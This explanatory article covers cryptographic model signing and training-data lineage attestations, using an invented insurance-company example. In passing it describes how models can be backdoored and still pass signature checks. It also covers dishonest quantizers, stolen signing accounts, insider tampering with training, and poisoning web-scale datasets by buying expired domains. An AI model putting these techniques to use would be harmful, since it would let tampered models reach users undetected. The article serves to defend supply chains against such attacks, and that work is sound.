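# Training-data lineage attestations and model signatures: what each proves about an AI model

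## The two claims that come with a model

A model signature and a training-data lineage attestation are two signed statements that a developer can publish with an AI model. The signature lets anyone who has the model's files check that they are the files a named party signed. The lineage attestation lists the data the developer trained the model on, and describes where that data came from and what the developer did to it. Both use the same cryptography, but they offer different kinds of assurance. A recipient can check the signature with only the files, the signer's identity and a little computing, whereas the files alone are rarely enough to establish whether the lineage attestation is true.

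In an invented example, an insurance company receives a language model with 7 billion parameters and 14 GB of files from an outside firm, the trainer. The trainer downloaded an open base model published by another organisation and trained it further, in 10,000 steps, on 1,000,000 records of insurance correspondence. Some records came from the trainer's own archive and the rest from data suppliers. The model comes with two small files: a signature, and a lineage attestation that identifies the base model, lists the million records and gives a source for each. The trainer signed both. The company wants customers to use the model, and its lawyers want to know whose letters it was trained on.

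### What is in the files

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output for a given input. At two bytes each, 7 billion weights take up 14 GB, which is almost the entire size of the model's files. In each training step, the program runs a small batch of records through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. If the program uses each record once, training on a million records in 10,000 steps means 100 records per step. Fine-tuning is training that starts from an existing model's weights, and it costs far less than training a large model from scratch.

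Fine-tuning doesn't leave a list of the training records in a model's weights. The weights have the same size and format after 10,000 steps as they did before the first. In October 2023 Google said that inspecting a model is not enough to find out whether somebody has planted bad behaviour in it, so users need to know how the developer made it. Google compared training to a software build, which turns source material into a product, and training data to one of the product's dependencies.

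A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash, so a document can identify a file by its hash.

A digital signature uses a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature over a document, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that document. To establish whose key it is, people rely on certificates and identity providers. In model signing, the document is the list of hashes of the model's files.

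Here, an attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, such as a model or a dataset. A hash ties the statement to the artifact, and a key or identity ties it to the signer. The word also has other meanings. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), which sets out an internet standard for publishing signed statements about products, lists two conflicting official definitions. In one, an attestation is a signature over measurements that a piece of hardware has stored. In the other, it is a statement that someone has shown that specified requirements are met. A trainer who only signs a list of records offers much less than the second definition requires, so a buyer who reads "attestation" in a contract should ask which sense the seller means.

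### Three kinds of claim

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose contributors include staff of Google, NVIDIA and IBM, divides signed claims about a model into three kinds in its paper *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). An integrity claim gives the model's hash. A provenance claim gives the process that produced the model and the inputs to that process. A property claim gives some other fact about the model, such as a benchmark score. Each claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A".

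In the example, the signature on the model files is an integrity claim and the lineage attestation is a provenance claim. A statement from the trainer that the model answers nine in ten test questions correctly would be a property claim. The company can check the integrity claim by recomputing the hashes, and it could check the property claim by rerunning the test questions if it can get them. It can't run a comparable check on the provenance claim because the trainer has the records and the logs of the training run.

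The integrity check shows only that a model's files match the ones somebody signed, which is slightly less than its advocates suggest. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a common open-source signing tool, and Google (2025) described the benefit as a check that the model in use "is exactly the model that was created by the developers". The Coalition for Secure AI itself warns that a malicious insider could tamper with the model between the end of training and publication, so it advises producers to sign as early as they can and again when they publish.

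The same paper divides signing practice into three levels of maturity, from basic integrity to lineage to structured attestations that feed automatic policy checks. The higher levels give the company more statements from the same trainer, in a form that software can read, but not stronger proof.

### Deciding whom to believe

The Coalition recommends that producers and recipients handle all such claims by the "claimant model". It comes from work on transparency logs, which are public records of signed statements that an operator can add to but can't delete from without detection. In Trillian's *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation of an open-source log, a claimant makes a claim, and a believer relies on it to do something that the believer would not do if the claim were false. A verifier can find out whether the claim is true, and an arbiter acts on false claims. One party may fill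 several roles. In the example, the trainer is the claimant and the insurance company is the believer, which relies on the trainer's claim when it puts the model in front of customers.

Under the Coalition's procedure, the recipient first decides whether it trusts the trainer to make claims of this sort, then validates the signature. If the signature is valid, the recipient can believe the contents, and if it later learns that the trainer made a false claim, it can trust the trainer less next time. The cryptography does not justify the initial trust, because a valid signature on the lineage attestation shows that the trainer made the statement, not that the statement is true.

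Nobody in this literature disputes that an attestation shows only what the producer claimed, though the wording is sometimes imprecise. The Coalition writes that recipients can identify whether a producer trained a model on a specific dataset, if the attestation contains that information. Recipients can identify only that the producer said so. Birkholz and colleagues are more careful, writing that issuers can make false statements, on purpose or by mistake, and that entering a statement in a public log proves only who produced it. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, observe that nothing prevents a publisher from lying in a model card, the descriptive sheet that usually comes with a model. They add that a signature alone gives the user no information about how the publisher produced the model.

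A signature on a false statement is still useful because it makes the statement hard to disown. Signing therefore seems more likely to increase producers' legal risk, although the Coalition claims that it makes them "immune to claims of negligence or liability". If the insurance company's lawyers one day find private letters in the training data, they could use the signed list that omits those letters as evidence against the trainer.

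The harder problem is that this discipline depends on somebody finding the lie. Trillian's documentation requires claims to be falsifiable, but its *Claimant Model In-Depth* notes that someone other than the believer usually has to test them. Its main example is the web certificate. A certificate authority claims that it has permission to certify a particular key for a website. A browser cannot tell whether this is true, but the website's owner can, so engineers built public logs where owners could look for certificates they had never requested. A lineage attestation has no obvious counterpart to the website owner. The people who see the training data work for the trainer, and they do not include those with the most reason to object to an omission, such as someone whose letters the trainer used without permission.

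Trillian describes two options for a believer, who can act on the claim now and rely on a verifier to catch falsehoods later, or wait until somebody has verified it. The choice depends on how much the believer stands to lose and on the claimant's reputation. The insurance company might reasonably take the trainer's word for a tool that drafts internal memos, but want much more evidence before it lets the model write to policyholders. Both options need a verifier. For the lineage attestation, one has to ask who could verify each claim separately, because the attestation bundles several claims that call for different evidence.

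### Four questions about the data

Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* gives an example of such a bundle. A fictional phone maker signs a short note with the hash and version number of each software update. By signing the note, it makes three claims: that the hash belongs to a genuine release, that no other update has the same version number, and that the update works and has no known security holes. Only the phone maker can vouch that the release is genuine. Anyone could look for duplicate version numbers. In the guide's example, an outside security company checks for security holes.

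"The training data is faithfully represented" comes apart in the same way. There are four questions in it, here put to the example:

1. *Identity*: is the dataset fixed? The attestation has to pin down exactly which 1,000,000 records it is about, so that nobody can later swap one for another unnoticed.
2. *Origin*: are the stated sources right? If the attestation gives a certain supplier's licensed archive as the source of 200,000 letters, the letters should have come from there.
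3. *Inclusion*: did the trainer use the declared data, meaning the data that the attestation names, in the training run that produced these weights?
4. *Completeness*: did the trainer use nothing else?

A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to the next. The trainer can publish a hash that identifies the million records exactly, even if 200,000 of them came from sources other than those the attestation states. It can describe every source correctly but train on only half the records, or none. It can also train on all of them and add 5,000 others without disclosing them.

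In question 3, "inclusion" means that a record passed through the model, but Meiklejohn and colleagues use the word to mean that an item is on a list of data. They propose that a trainer publish a commitment, a hash that binds the trainer to the list without revealing it, and later prove that a given item is or is not on the list. They note that such a proof does not establish that the list matches the data the trainer used, and that it becomes meaningful only once something else has established that. A record can be on the list without ever having passed through the model.

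Completeness is the most demanding of the four. It is a claim about everything outside the list, so the company cannot verify it by studying the million declared records. A single extra record in any of the 10,000 steps makes the claim false. The trainer may also never have made the claim. The Coalition's formula for provenance, a process "with inputs I", doesn't specify whether I is all the inputs or only some, so a trainer could sign a true list of a million records without mentioning others. Anyone who drafts or accepts a lineage attestation should make sure it says explicitly that nothing else went in.

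That sentence also needs a stated scope. In the example it can cover only the fine-tuning run, because the publisher had already trained the base model on data that the trainer may know almost nothing about. Meiklejohn and colleagues accept this division of labour, in which a party that fine-tunes a model could prove that it introduced no new copyrighted images and leave scrutiny of the much larger base model to others. That seems fair to the trainer, but the company's lawyers asked whose letters went into the model, and some of those letters may have been used to train the base model.

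### Who might misstate what

An outsider who can pass for the trainer can misstate all four things by publishing a different model with a different attestation. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, which could have let strangers upload malicious models under other people's names. Signatures protect well against this unless the outsider has also obtained the trainer's signing key or identity. An outsider can also attack identity less visibly. If the declared dataset is a list of web addresses rather than a set of hashed records, whoever controls one of the addresses can change the content there without changing the list.

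Data suppliers mostly threaten the accuracy of an attestation's claims about where the data came from. Suppose a supplier copies 200,000 letters from a competitor and sells them to the trainer as its own licensed archive. The trainer, in good faith, enters "licensed archive" in the attestation and signs it. The statement is false even though the signature is valid and the signer is honest.

An insider at the trainer can undermine both inclusion and completeness. For example, one employee might hash the declared records on Monday, and another might add 500 records of his own to the training queue on Tuesday. The manager who signs the attestation on Friday would not know. Meiklejohn and colleagues note at least one documented case of interference with a real training process. It happened at ByteDance, which fired an intern over it, according to press reports from October 2024.

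The trainer can also misstate any of the four, and its motive is clearest for completeness, given the number of copyright suits that model developers now face. It can do so without compromising anyone else, because it runs the machines that generate the claims and can sign them in its own name. Outsiders face a harder task, since, as the Coalition for Secure AI argues, attackers who want to hide their part must compromise several parties, such as both the machines that generate a claim and the infrastructure that signs it.

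A claim can also be false without bad intent. Trillian lists bugs and human error among the reasons claimants make false claims, alongside greed, coercion and stolen keys. A training script that mistakenly reads from last month's folder can make both inclusion and completeness false.

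## Signing and checking the model files

The signature is the only one of the trainer's two statements that the insurance company can test for itself. Common software for this has existed since April 2025, when the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool. In June it published the tool's file format as a standard, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a format for models of any type and size. Because the standard is separate from the tool, other programs can write and read the same signatures.

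### From 14 GB of files to one signature

Suppose the trainer's model is a folder of five files. Three hold the weights, one holds the model's settings, and one holds the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. The signing program computes a hash of each file and writes the file names and hashes into a list called the manifest. It then signs the manifest, which is smaller than a kilobyte, instead of the 14 GB of model files.

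Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the layers of the standard format that holds the manifest and its signature. The program first puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, a common format for claims about software, which lists each file with its hash and gives the type of claim. It then signs the statement and stores the statement and signature together in a Dead Simple Signing Envelope, so that nobody has to keep track of two files. A Sigstore bundle wraps the envelope and adds what a recipient needs to check the signature, such as the signer's public key or certificate. Sigstore is an open-source project that also runs a signing service, but the trainer gets a bundle in this format even without using the service.

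The program saves the bundle as a separate file, called model.sig by default, and does not change the model's own files. The Coalition for Secure AI prefers a separate file to a signature embedded in the model file, because embedding would require signing tools to handle each model format differently, and new formats keep appearing.

One signature over the whole list of hashes lets a recipient detect whether somebody has combined the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another. If the trainer instead signed each of the five files separately, as some Linux distributors do with software packages, every signature in that combination would still be valid. Listing a separate hash for each file lets the program hash several files at once, and lets a recipient who needs only some of the files check only those.

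### What the recipient checks

The company needs the folder, the signature file and the identity of the signer it expects. It should get that identity from somewhere other than the download, such as its contract with the trainer. If it accepts whatever identity comes with the download, it learns only that somebody signed the model. In an OpenSSF interview in July 2026, Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's working group on AI, gave the example of Llama models, which Meta develops and several Hugging Face accounts offer. One account belongs to Meta, and the others to security researchers who want to show that a familiar name isn't enough.

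The check itself has three steps:

1. Compare the signer's identity with the expected one.
2. Check the signature over the manifest with the signer's public key.
3. Recompute the hash of every file and compare it with the manifest.

With *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), Sigstore's October release of the tool, the company can do all of this in one command once it has supplied the identity. Red Hat demonstrates this on a small IBM model. The first check after signing succeeds. The demonstrator then deletes the settings file and runs the check again, which fails with the message "Signature mismatch". That wording is a little misleading, because the signature over the manifest is still valid but the folder no longer matches the manifest.

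If all three steps succeed, the company knows that the files listed in the manifest have not changed since they were signed with a particular key or account. The tool leaves some files out of the manifest, such as those that belong to the version-control program Git. The check does not cover anything that happened before the signing, and anyone who controls the key or account can sign.

The company can establish this much on its own because the test needs no secret. A hash depends only on a file's contents, so the company's computer gets the same hash from the same file as the trainer's, and a public key is enough to check a signature. Neither the trainer nor the website hosting the model can influence the result. This is why the Coalition writes that signing completely eliminates the risk of a dishonest or hacked distributor altering the model.

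That holds only if the recipient gets the signer's key or identity through a channel the distributor doesn't control. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the company's public certificate from the same catalogue service that supplies the model and the signature. An attacker who took over that service could replace all three. A careful recipient would get the certificate once, confirm it through another channel and keep a copy.

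### Long-lived keys or a public log

Traditionally, the trainer signs with a key pair that lasts for years. The trainer has to guard the private key that whole time, because anyone who copies it can sign as the trainer until somebody notices and warns every recipient. OMS accepts such keys, certificates from a company's own certificate authority and, since version 1.1, keys in hardware security devices.

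OpenSSF recommends Sigstore's service instead, so the trainer doesn't have to keep a signing key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the procedure. An employee or an automated training job proves its identity through an existing account, such as one with Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues that account a certificate that is valid only long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into Sigstore's transparency log, and the signer receives proof that they are there. The bundle includes this proof, so recipients can still check the signature after the certificate expires.

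Signers can use the log to find signatures they did not make. Suppose an intruder takes over the trainer's account one Sunday and signs an altered model. The insurance company's check would succeed, because the signature is valid and the identity is the expected one. But the signature is in a public log, so the trainer can check the log and find a signature from a day when it released nothing, just as the website owner can look for certificates it never requested.

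This works only if the trainer checks the log. Sigstore advises signers to monitor it for their own identity, and in October 2025 it was still developing a tool to do this for them. An insider with access to the company's account can obtain a certificate and sign a model, and a signer can use one identity to sign two versions of a model and give them to different customers. The log preserves the evidence in both cases, but somebody has to find it and act on it. The procedure therefore doesn't support the claim in Sigstore's launch post that monitoring the log keeps a dishonest employee from passing off new models as the company's own, or Google's claim that the log ensures that every user gets exactly the same model.

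*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) recommends keys or ordinary certificates for servers without internet access, because checking a Sigstore signature requires contact with Sigstore's public infrastructure. An organisation can also run a private copy of Sigstore, but it then has to persuade outsiders to trust a log that it operates.

### How long it takes

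Sigstore has published times for signing and checking models on two machines. They come from a single run of a pre-1.0 development version, so they are only a rough guide to the speed of today's tool. The larger machine had 48 virtual processors (AMD EPYC 7B12) and 200 GB of memory, and the smaller one had 2 (Intel Xeon, 2.2 GHz) and 4 GB.

| Size of model | Larger machine: sign | Larger machine: check | Smaller machine: sign | Smaller machine: check |
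|---|---|---|---|---|
| 215 MB | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 1.9 s | 1.6 s |
| 2.8 GB | 1.9 s | 1.4 s | 13.8 s | 25.9 s |
| 3.3 GB | 1.6 s | 1.1 s | 22.7 s | 23.3 s |
| 14 GB | 2.1 s | 1.8 s | about 2 min | about 2 min |

The 14 GB model is Falcon-7B, which is the same size as the model in the example. Signing and checking take about equally long because nearly all of the time goes into hashing. These figures are for a method that splits files into 1 GB pieces and hashes them in parallel. An older method took 12.2 seconds to sign the 14 GB model on the larger machine. On the smaller machine, which had only two processors to share the work, the newer method was no faster than the older one.

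The time that hashing adds depends on when the recipient does it. Kliukovkin measured this by downloading model-sized files to a cloud server with 8 virtual processors and 32 GB of memory. Downloading 14 GB took 190.3 seconds without hashing, 190.4 seconds with hashing during the download, and 203.6 seconds with hashing afterwards as a separate step. At 140 GB, the separate step added 53%, or nearly 20 minutes, because the files no longer fitted in memory and the server had to read them from disk again. Hashing during the download still added less than 0.1%. Kliukovkin did not measure how long it takes to check the signature itself, but that time does not grow with the size of the model.

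*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that hashing on ordinary processors scales too poorly to sign and check models at every stage of their life, since the largest exceed 1 TB. It proposes hashing them on graphics processors instead. *Sentry* (2025) also focuses on hashing, for datasets as well as models. The benchmark suggests that the problem depends heavily on the machine. If hashing time simply grows with size, 1 TB would take a little over two minutes on the larger machine and almost two and a half hours on the smaller one. A developer who signs a checkpoint of a very large model every hour may need something faster. The insurance company has only 14 GB to check, so hashing time is no reason to skip the check.

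### When the check succeeds and the model is still wrong

Checking a signature can reveal only changes made to a model after signing. Google says signing lets users trust a model if they assume nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. The later a model is signed, the more steps users have to assume were secure. NVIDIA signs its models just before publication, after training, optimisation and packaging, so a model altered at any of those stages would still be published with a valid NVIDIA signature.

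The signature also does not show that the maker meant well. A trainer can build a model that behaves badly on certain inputs and sign it under its own name, and every step of the check will succeed.

An attacker doesn't always need a new signature because, as Kliukovkin points out, anything the trusted identity has ever signed will pass. Someone who controls the storage could replace the current model with a different one from the same trainer, or with last year's version, which has a fault the trainer has since corrected. Kliukovkin therefore proposes that recipients specify the expected model and, where possible, its version, as well as the signer. A recipient that wants only one release can also record its hash.

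People often run model files that the developer did not sign. To run a model on an ordinary computer, they often choose a quantized version, which stores each weight in fewer bits, such as about 4 instead of 16. Quantization produces a new file with a new hash, so the developer's signature does not cover it. The quantizer, usually a third party, could sign the new file, but Liu and Tsai (2026) observe in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest quantizer's signature on a backdoored file would be just as valid. To verify that the new file came from the signed original, a recipient has to quantize the original again and check that the result has the same hash as the new file.

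Liu and Tsai examined whether publishers disclose enough for that. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantized models. None of the 198 repositories in scope recorded the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings. These details matter because some compilers merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds slightly differently and can change the stored weights.

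They then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories whose publisher had documented more than most. Using only the information on the model cards, they reproduced one file, which was not among the four 4-bit files. Once they added the compiler setting and, where needed, the precision used for each part of the model, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on one common processor type. The eighth, a 4-bit version of a model with 7 billion parameters, did not match under any of the six configurations they tried. A mismatch is therefore poor evidence of tampering unless the recipient knows the original environment. If the insurance company wants a smaller model, its best course is to check the trainer's 14 GB model, quantize it itself and sign the result with its own key.

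The model files can also change after they are checked. A recipient might verify them when they arrive and load them a month later from a disk that other people can write to. The Coalition advises checking straight after the download and, ideally, again immediately before loading.

### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA is the clearest case of large-scale signing. Since March 2025, a month before version 1.0 of the tool came out, it has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue. The catalogue marks these models with a "Signed" badge. NVIDIA illustrates the badge with the page for Meta's Llama 3.1, whose signature users check with NVIDIA's certificate. The signature therefore shows that NVIDIA published that copy of the files, but doesn't establish that they match what Meta released.

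It is less clear how far Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, has adopted OMS. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists it among the model hubs that have integrated OMS, but also calls the work an experiment and describes a prototype. In the prototype, Kaggle automatically signs each model on upload, using the uploader's identity on the site, and later checks the signature and displays the result. A year later, in the interview, Maruseac described the same arrangement as something his group had been working on with Kaggle. Neither source gives the number of signed models. Automatic signing saves model authors effort, but it also lets someone who steals an author's account get a valid signature just by uploading a model.

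Hugging Face had no comparable feature in late 2025, according to ralphbean in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, a discussion on the signing project's site. According to the same discussion, the project planned to approach the company. A trainer can still upload an OMS signature to Hugging Face alongside the model, and recipients can check it themselves.

The site does offer an older kind of signature. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains how uploaders can sign commits, the individual changes to a repository. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the site's own "verified" mark. A reply on the company's forum, in the thread *Location of Public GPG Keys*, confirms this and gives no date for making the keys available.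 Without the key, a recipient has to trust the site's result, though a signature should make that trust unnecessary.

The software is still changing. Version 1.1 came out in October 2025, and the package's listing still labeled it "alpha", meaning an early release, although Google had called version 1.0 the first stable one. In July 2026 Maruseac expected 1.2 soon and was planning a second major version that would also cover datasets. He acknowledged that version 1.0 had caused compatibility problems because it dropped a test format that some early adopters were already using. Anyone who archives signatures for years should keep a copy of the software that can read them.

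Checking lags further behind than signing. Kliukovkin writes that recipients who download models to servers still have to set up verification by hand. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on for Kubernetes, the widely used system for running programs on groups of servers. The add-on checks model signatures before the programs that use the models start. An administrator has to install it and mark the programs it applies to. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, a platform for running models on Kubernetes, and the proposal was still under review in July 2026. Maruseac hopes that PyTorch and other machine-learning libraries will one day refuse to load a model whose signature fails verification, and that tools such as Ollama, which download models behind the scenes, will check signatures too.

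For now, the insurance company has to add the check to its own deployment script. The script should stop if the signature is missing as well as if it is wrong, because someone who can replace the model in storage can also delete the signature beside it.

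## Fixing the identity of a dataset

The trainer's lineage attestation first has to specify which 1,000,000 records it covers. A name such as "claims archive 2025" is not enough, because people can change the archive's contents without changing its name. As with the model files, the trainer has to put the records into a fixed form, hash them and sign the hash.

Fixing the identity of a dataset takes more preparation than fixing that of a model. Training produces a finished set of files, whereas a dataset usually begins as several databases and folders that people keep correcting and adding to. The trainer first takes a snapshot, a copy that nobody edits afterwards. The trainer then decides the order of the records and how to write each one as bytes, including the character encoding and the order of the fields. Others must use the same choices to compute the same hash from the same records.

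The simplest way to hash the snapshot is to list its files and their hashes in a manifest, as for a model. *From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025) describes how the OpenSSF project could cover both datasets and models in a single manifest. That would fix the dataset's identity, but if the trainer packs the million letters into 50 files, each hash covers 20,000 letters. The trainer then can't show that one letter is in the dataset without handing over the other 19,999 in the same file. To avoid this, the trainer has to hash each letter separately.

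### One hash for a million records

A million SHA-256 hashes take up 32 MB, at 32 bytes each. A Merkle tree, also called a hash tree, condenses them into one. The program joins each record's hash with its neighbour and hashes the pair, which leaves 500,000 hashes. It pairs and hashes those to get 250,000, and continues until only one hash, the root, remains after 20 rounds. The trainer puts the root in the attestation and signs it. Changing one letter in a record changes every hash above that record, including the root.

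To let the company check whether a particular letter is in the dataset, the trainer gives it the letter's position and 20 hashes, one for each round. The company hashes the letter, joins the result with the first of the 20, hashes the pair, and repeats this with the other 19. If the final hash matches the signed root, the letter is in the dataset, because nobody can feasibly find hashes that would lead from a missing letter to that root. The 20 hashes come to 640 bytes, and a dataset twice as large would need only one more hash.

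The company can also use the tree for spot checks. Once the trainer has signed the root and the number of records, the company picks 300 positions at random and asks for the letters there. If 1% of the million records aren't insurance correspondence, the sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one. The trainer can't substitute better letters, because they wouldn't match the signed root. Getting permission to read 300 private letters may be harder than handling the proofs, which total less than 200 KB.

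### Showing that a letter is not there

The company's lawyers are more likely to ask for proof that a letter is not in the dataset. In an unsorted tree, the letter's hash could be anywhere, so the trainer would have to reveal all the record hashes. If the program sorts the hashes before it builds the tree, the letter's hash could be in only one place. The trainer shows the two hashes on either side of that place and proves that they are adjacent. This takes at most about 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes.

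A simple sorted tree has two weaknesses. A dishonest trainer could put a letter in the wrong place and then show that the right place is empty. The proof also reveals the hashes of neighbouring records, so someone who guesses the wording of a standard letter could hash the guess and check whether it matches one of them.

Meiklejohn and colleagues' dataset proposal deals with both. The trainer computes each record's position from its content and a secret key, using a function whose result it can prove correct without revealing the key, so each record has only one valid position. Each entry in the tree is a hash of the record and a random number, which prevents outsiders from testing their guesses. When someone asks about a letter, the trainer proves which position belongs to it and whether the tree has an entry there. The person asking learns nothing about the other records.

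Committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds in the paper's test, and each proof took tens of microseconds to produce or check. The text mentions tests with up to 10 billion entries, but the plotted timings stop at 100 million. If the time grows in proportion to the size, committing to a million records would take about a second, so computing time is no obstacle.

A proof of absence covers only one exact string of bytes. If a policyholder submits her letter with an extra space at the end, its hash will not be in the tree, and the trainer can prove that this version is absent even though it trained on the letter. A dishonest trainer could change one character in every record before hashing and then deny having any of the originals. A proof that a record is present is therefore much better evidence than a proof that one is absent. Publishing the rules for turning a letter into bytes helps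 honest parties, but it doesn't catch edited copies.

### Which version to hash, and when

A letter goes through several forms before training. It might arrive as a PDF, and a program then extracts the text. Filters remove duplicates or strip out names, and the tokenizer converts the remaining text into numbers. Each form has its own hash. A hash of the raw file lets the supplier check it against their own copy. A hash of the tokenized data is closest to what the model was trained on, but it changes with the tokenizer, and the author of a letter would need the same software to reproduce that hash. Ideally, the trainer signs a root hash for each stage and records the software, version and settings used to produce the next. Anyone with access to the data can then rerun a stage and compare the result with the signed root.

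*RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the stage of hashing matters. Its text dataset was built from 26 crawls of German university websites, which had captured PDFs 84.9 million times. These captures contained 15.0 million byte-distinct files. After text recognition and the removal of very short results, 13.0 million texts remained, of which 10.6 million were distinct. So 2.4 million files had distinct raw-data hashes but duplicated text already in the dataset.

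Idahl and colleagues identify each record by a shortened SHA-256 hash of the extracted text. They don't clean up text from web pages any further before hashing it, so a different extraction program, or the same one with other settings, could give the same page a different identifier. Text recognition for the PDFs took about 10,000 hours on H100 graphics processors, and repeating all of it to check the conversion would take a similar amount of computing.

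The trainer must also choose when to commit. If it signs the root before training and enters it in a public log, it can't later drop a letter whose author has complained. But if its plans change during training, the root will describe data that it didn't use. If it signs only afterwards, it can describe the run as it happened, but it already knows which letters might cause trouble. Signing at both times takes little extra work, and the trainer then has to explain any difference between the roots. The early entry should name the training run it belongs to, because otherwise the trainer could log several roots and later pick the most convenient.

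A root identifies the records but doesn't specify how the trainer used them. In the example, the trainer could run 14,000 steps instead of 10,000, so that the model reads 200,000 of the letters three times and the rest once. This would produce a different model from a dataset with the same root. The attestation should therefore also give the number of passes, the weight of each source in the mix, and the order of the records. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) proposes a signed tree that holds a numbered list of record hashes, the record numbers in the order training used them, the random seeds and the training settings. In the example, the ordered list of record numbers would take about 4 MB at four bytes per number.

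### Two honest parties, two hashes

A trainer and a supplier can hash the same 200,000 letters and get different roots, even if the letters look identical on screen. A single difference in how they store or order the letters is enough. The trainer's files might mark the end of a line with one character, as is usual on Linux, while the supplier's use two, as on Windows. One of them might store "é" as a single character and the other as an "e" followed by an accent, or one might sort the letters by date and the other by customer number.

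A mismatch therefore doesn't mean that anyone has cheated. If only a few records differ, the parties can find them by comparing their trees branch by branch. If every record differs, the cause is probably the format. The parties can avoid most of these mismatches by agreeing on an encoding, line ending and sort order before hashing.

The differences are larger when the dataset is a list of web links. Many image datasets contain only links and captions, because the images would take up too much storage or the publisher isn't allowed to distribute them, so each user downloads the images separately. The list can keep the same hash for years while the images behind the links change.

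In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed how an attacker could exploit this. Anyone who buys an expired web domain can put new images at its old addresses. For $60, the researchers could have gained control of 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images listed in LAION-400M. They found no evidence that anyone had tried this, and ordinary changes were far more common. They compared the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M, an image dataset, downloaded in 2018, with what the same links returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still had the same hash. Resizing an image or saving it in another format changes its hash.

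Carlini and colleagues propose that the publisher add a SHA-256 hash of each image to the list, and that the download program discard any image that doesn't match. Six of the datasets they studied adopted this. LAION had previously published hashes for a larger collection, but it had computed them from the text of the link and caption, so they didn't protect the images. The download program also has to check the hashes. Two older datasets of faces came with image hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them.

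Strict checking can leave a user with much less data. A user who downloaded Conceptual Captions 3M in 2023 and checked every hash would have kept a third of the original images. A perceptual hash, which is designed to stay the same when somebody resizes or slightly alters an image, would keep more of them. But it can't replace an exact hash in an attestation, because an attacker can craft a different image with a matching perceptual hash.

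Reports since then suggest that people who use the same list still end up with different data. *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) counted 1.12 billion working links among the 1.39 billion in DataComp-1B, another list of images, or about 81%. *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) reports that less than 90% of the images in its DataComp lists could be downloaded, and its models came close to the reference results without matching them. Download settings also affect which images are kept. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) used a download program set to reject any image less than 256 pixels on its shorter side, and by April 2026 this rule accounted for most of the DataComp images lost after downloading. All three papers can truthfully name DataComp as a source, though the images they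 used almost certainly differ.

Even a matching number of records does little to prove that two datasets are the same. *Theia* (2026) collected exactly 100,000 images from Incidents1M, a dataset of image links, by replacing each failed link with another from the 1.7 million that remained. Two teams that used this method in different months would both get 100,000 images, but probably not the same ones.

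The alternative is to store and distribute the images themselves, as *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) recommends for openly licensed images and *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does for images in the public domain. A trainer that can't redistribute the images it downloads can still keep a private copy and hash it. The list of links then only records where the data came from.

### Data that keeps changing

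A letter writer may ask the trainer to delete her letter. The trainer can do this and compute a new root, but the existing model was trained on the old dataset, so its attestation has to keep the old root. The trainer can delete the text, leave only the letter's hash in the old tree, and still prove that the other letters were there. If the hash was computed from the letter and a random number, as in the scheme of Meiklejohn and colleagues, the trainer should delete that number too. Nobody can then use the remaining hash to test whether a particular letter was in the data, or verify that entry again.

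When the maintainers of *Public Domain 12M* must remove an image, they replace it with a similar one from a reserve of about 25 million. The replacement keeps the dataset the same size and probably makes little difference to most users, but it creates a new dataset that needs its own version number and root. Sometimes a publisher withdraws a whole dataset. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* reported in 2024 that the LAION datasets were no longer public because they contained child sexual abuse material. Anyone who has only the hash of a withdrawn dataset has no public copy to compare it with.

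A trainer that feeds in new letters as they arrive never has a complete snapshot. It can close a segment each day, compute its root, and include that root in the next day's segment. Removing a day's letters afterward would then change every later root. Even a published snapshot may not represent a single moment. Wikipedia publishes a copy of its English edition twice a month, and copying takes nearly a day, according to Carlini and colleagues. The copy can include an afternoon edit to one article but miss a morning edit to another. An attestation should therefore give the hash of the copy, not just its date. A valid hash does not rule out that a vandal changed an article shortly before the program copied it.

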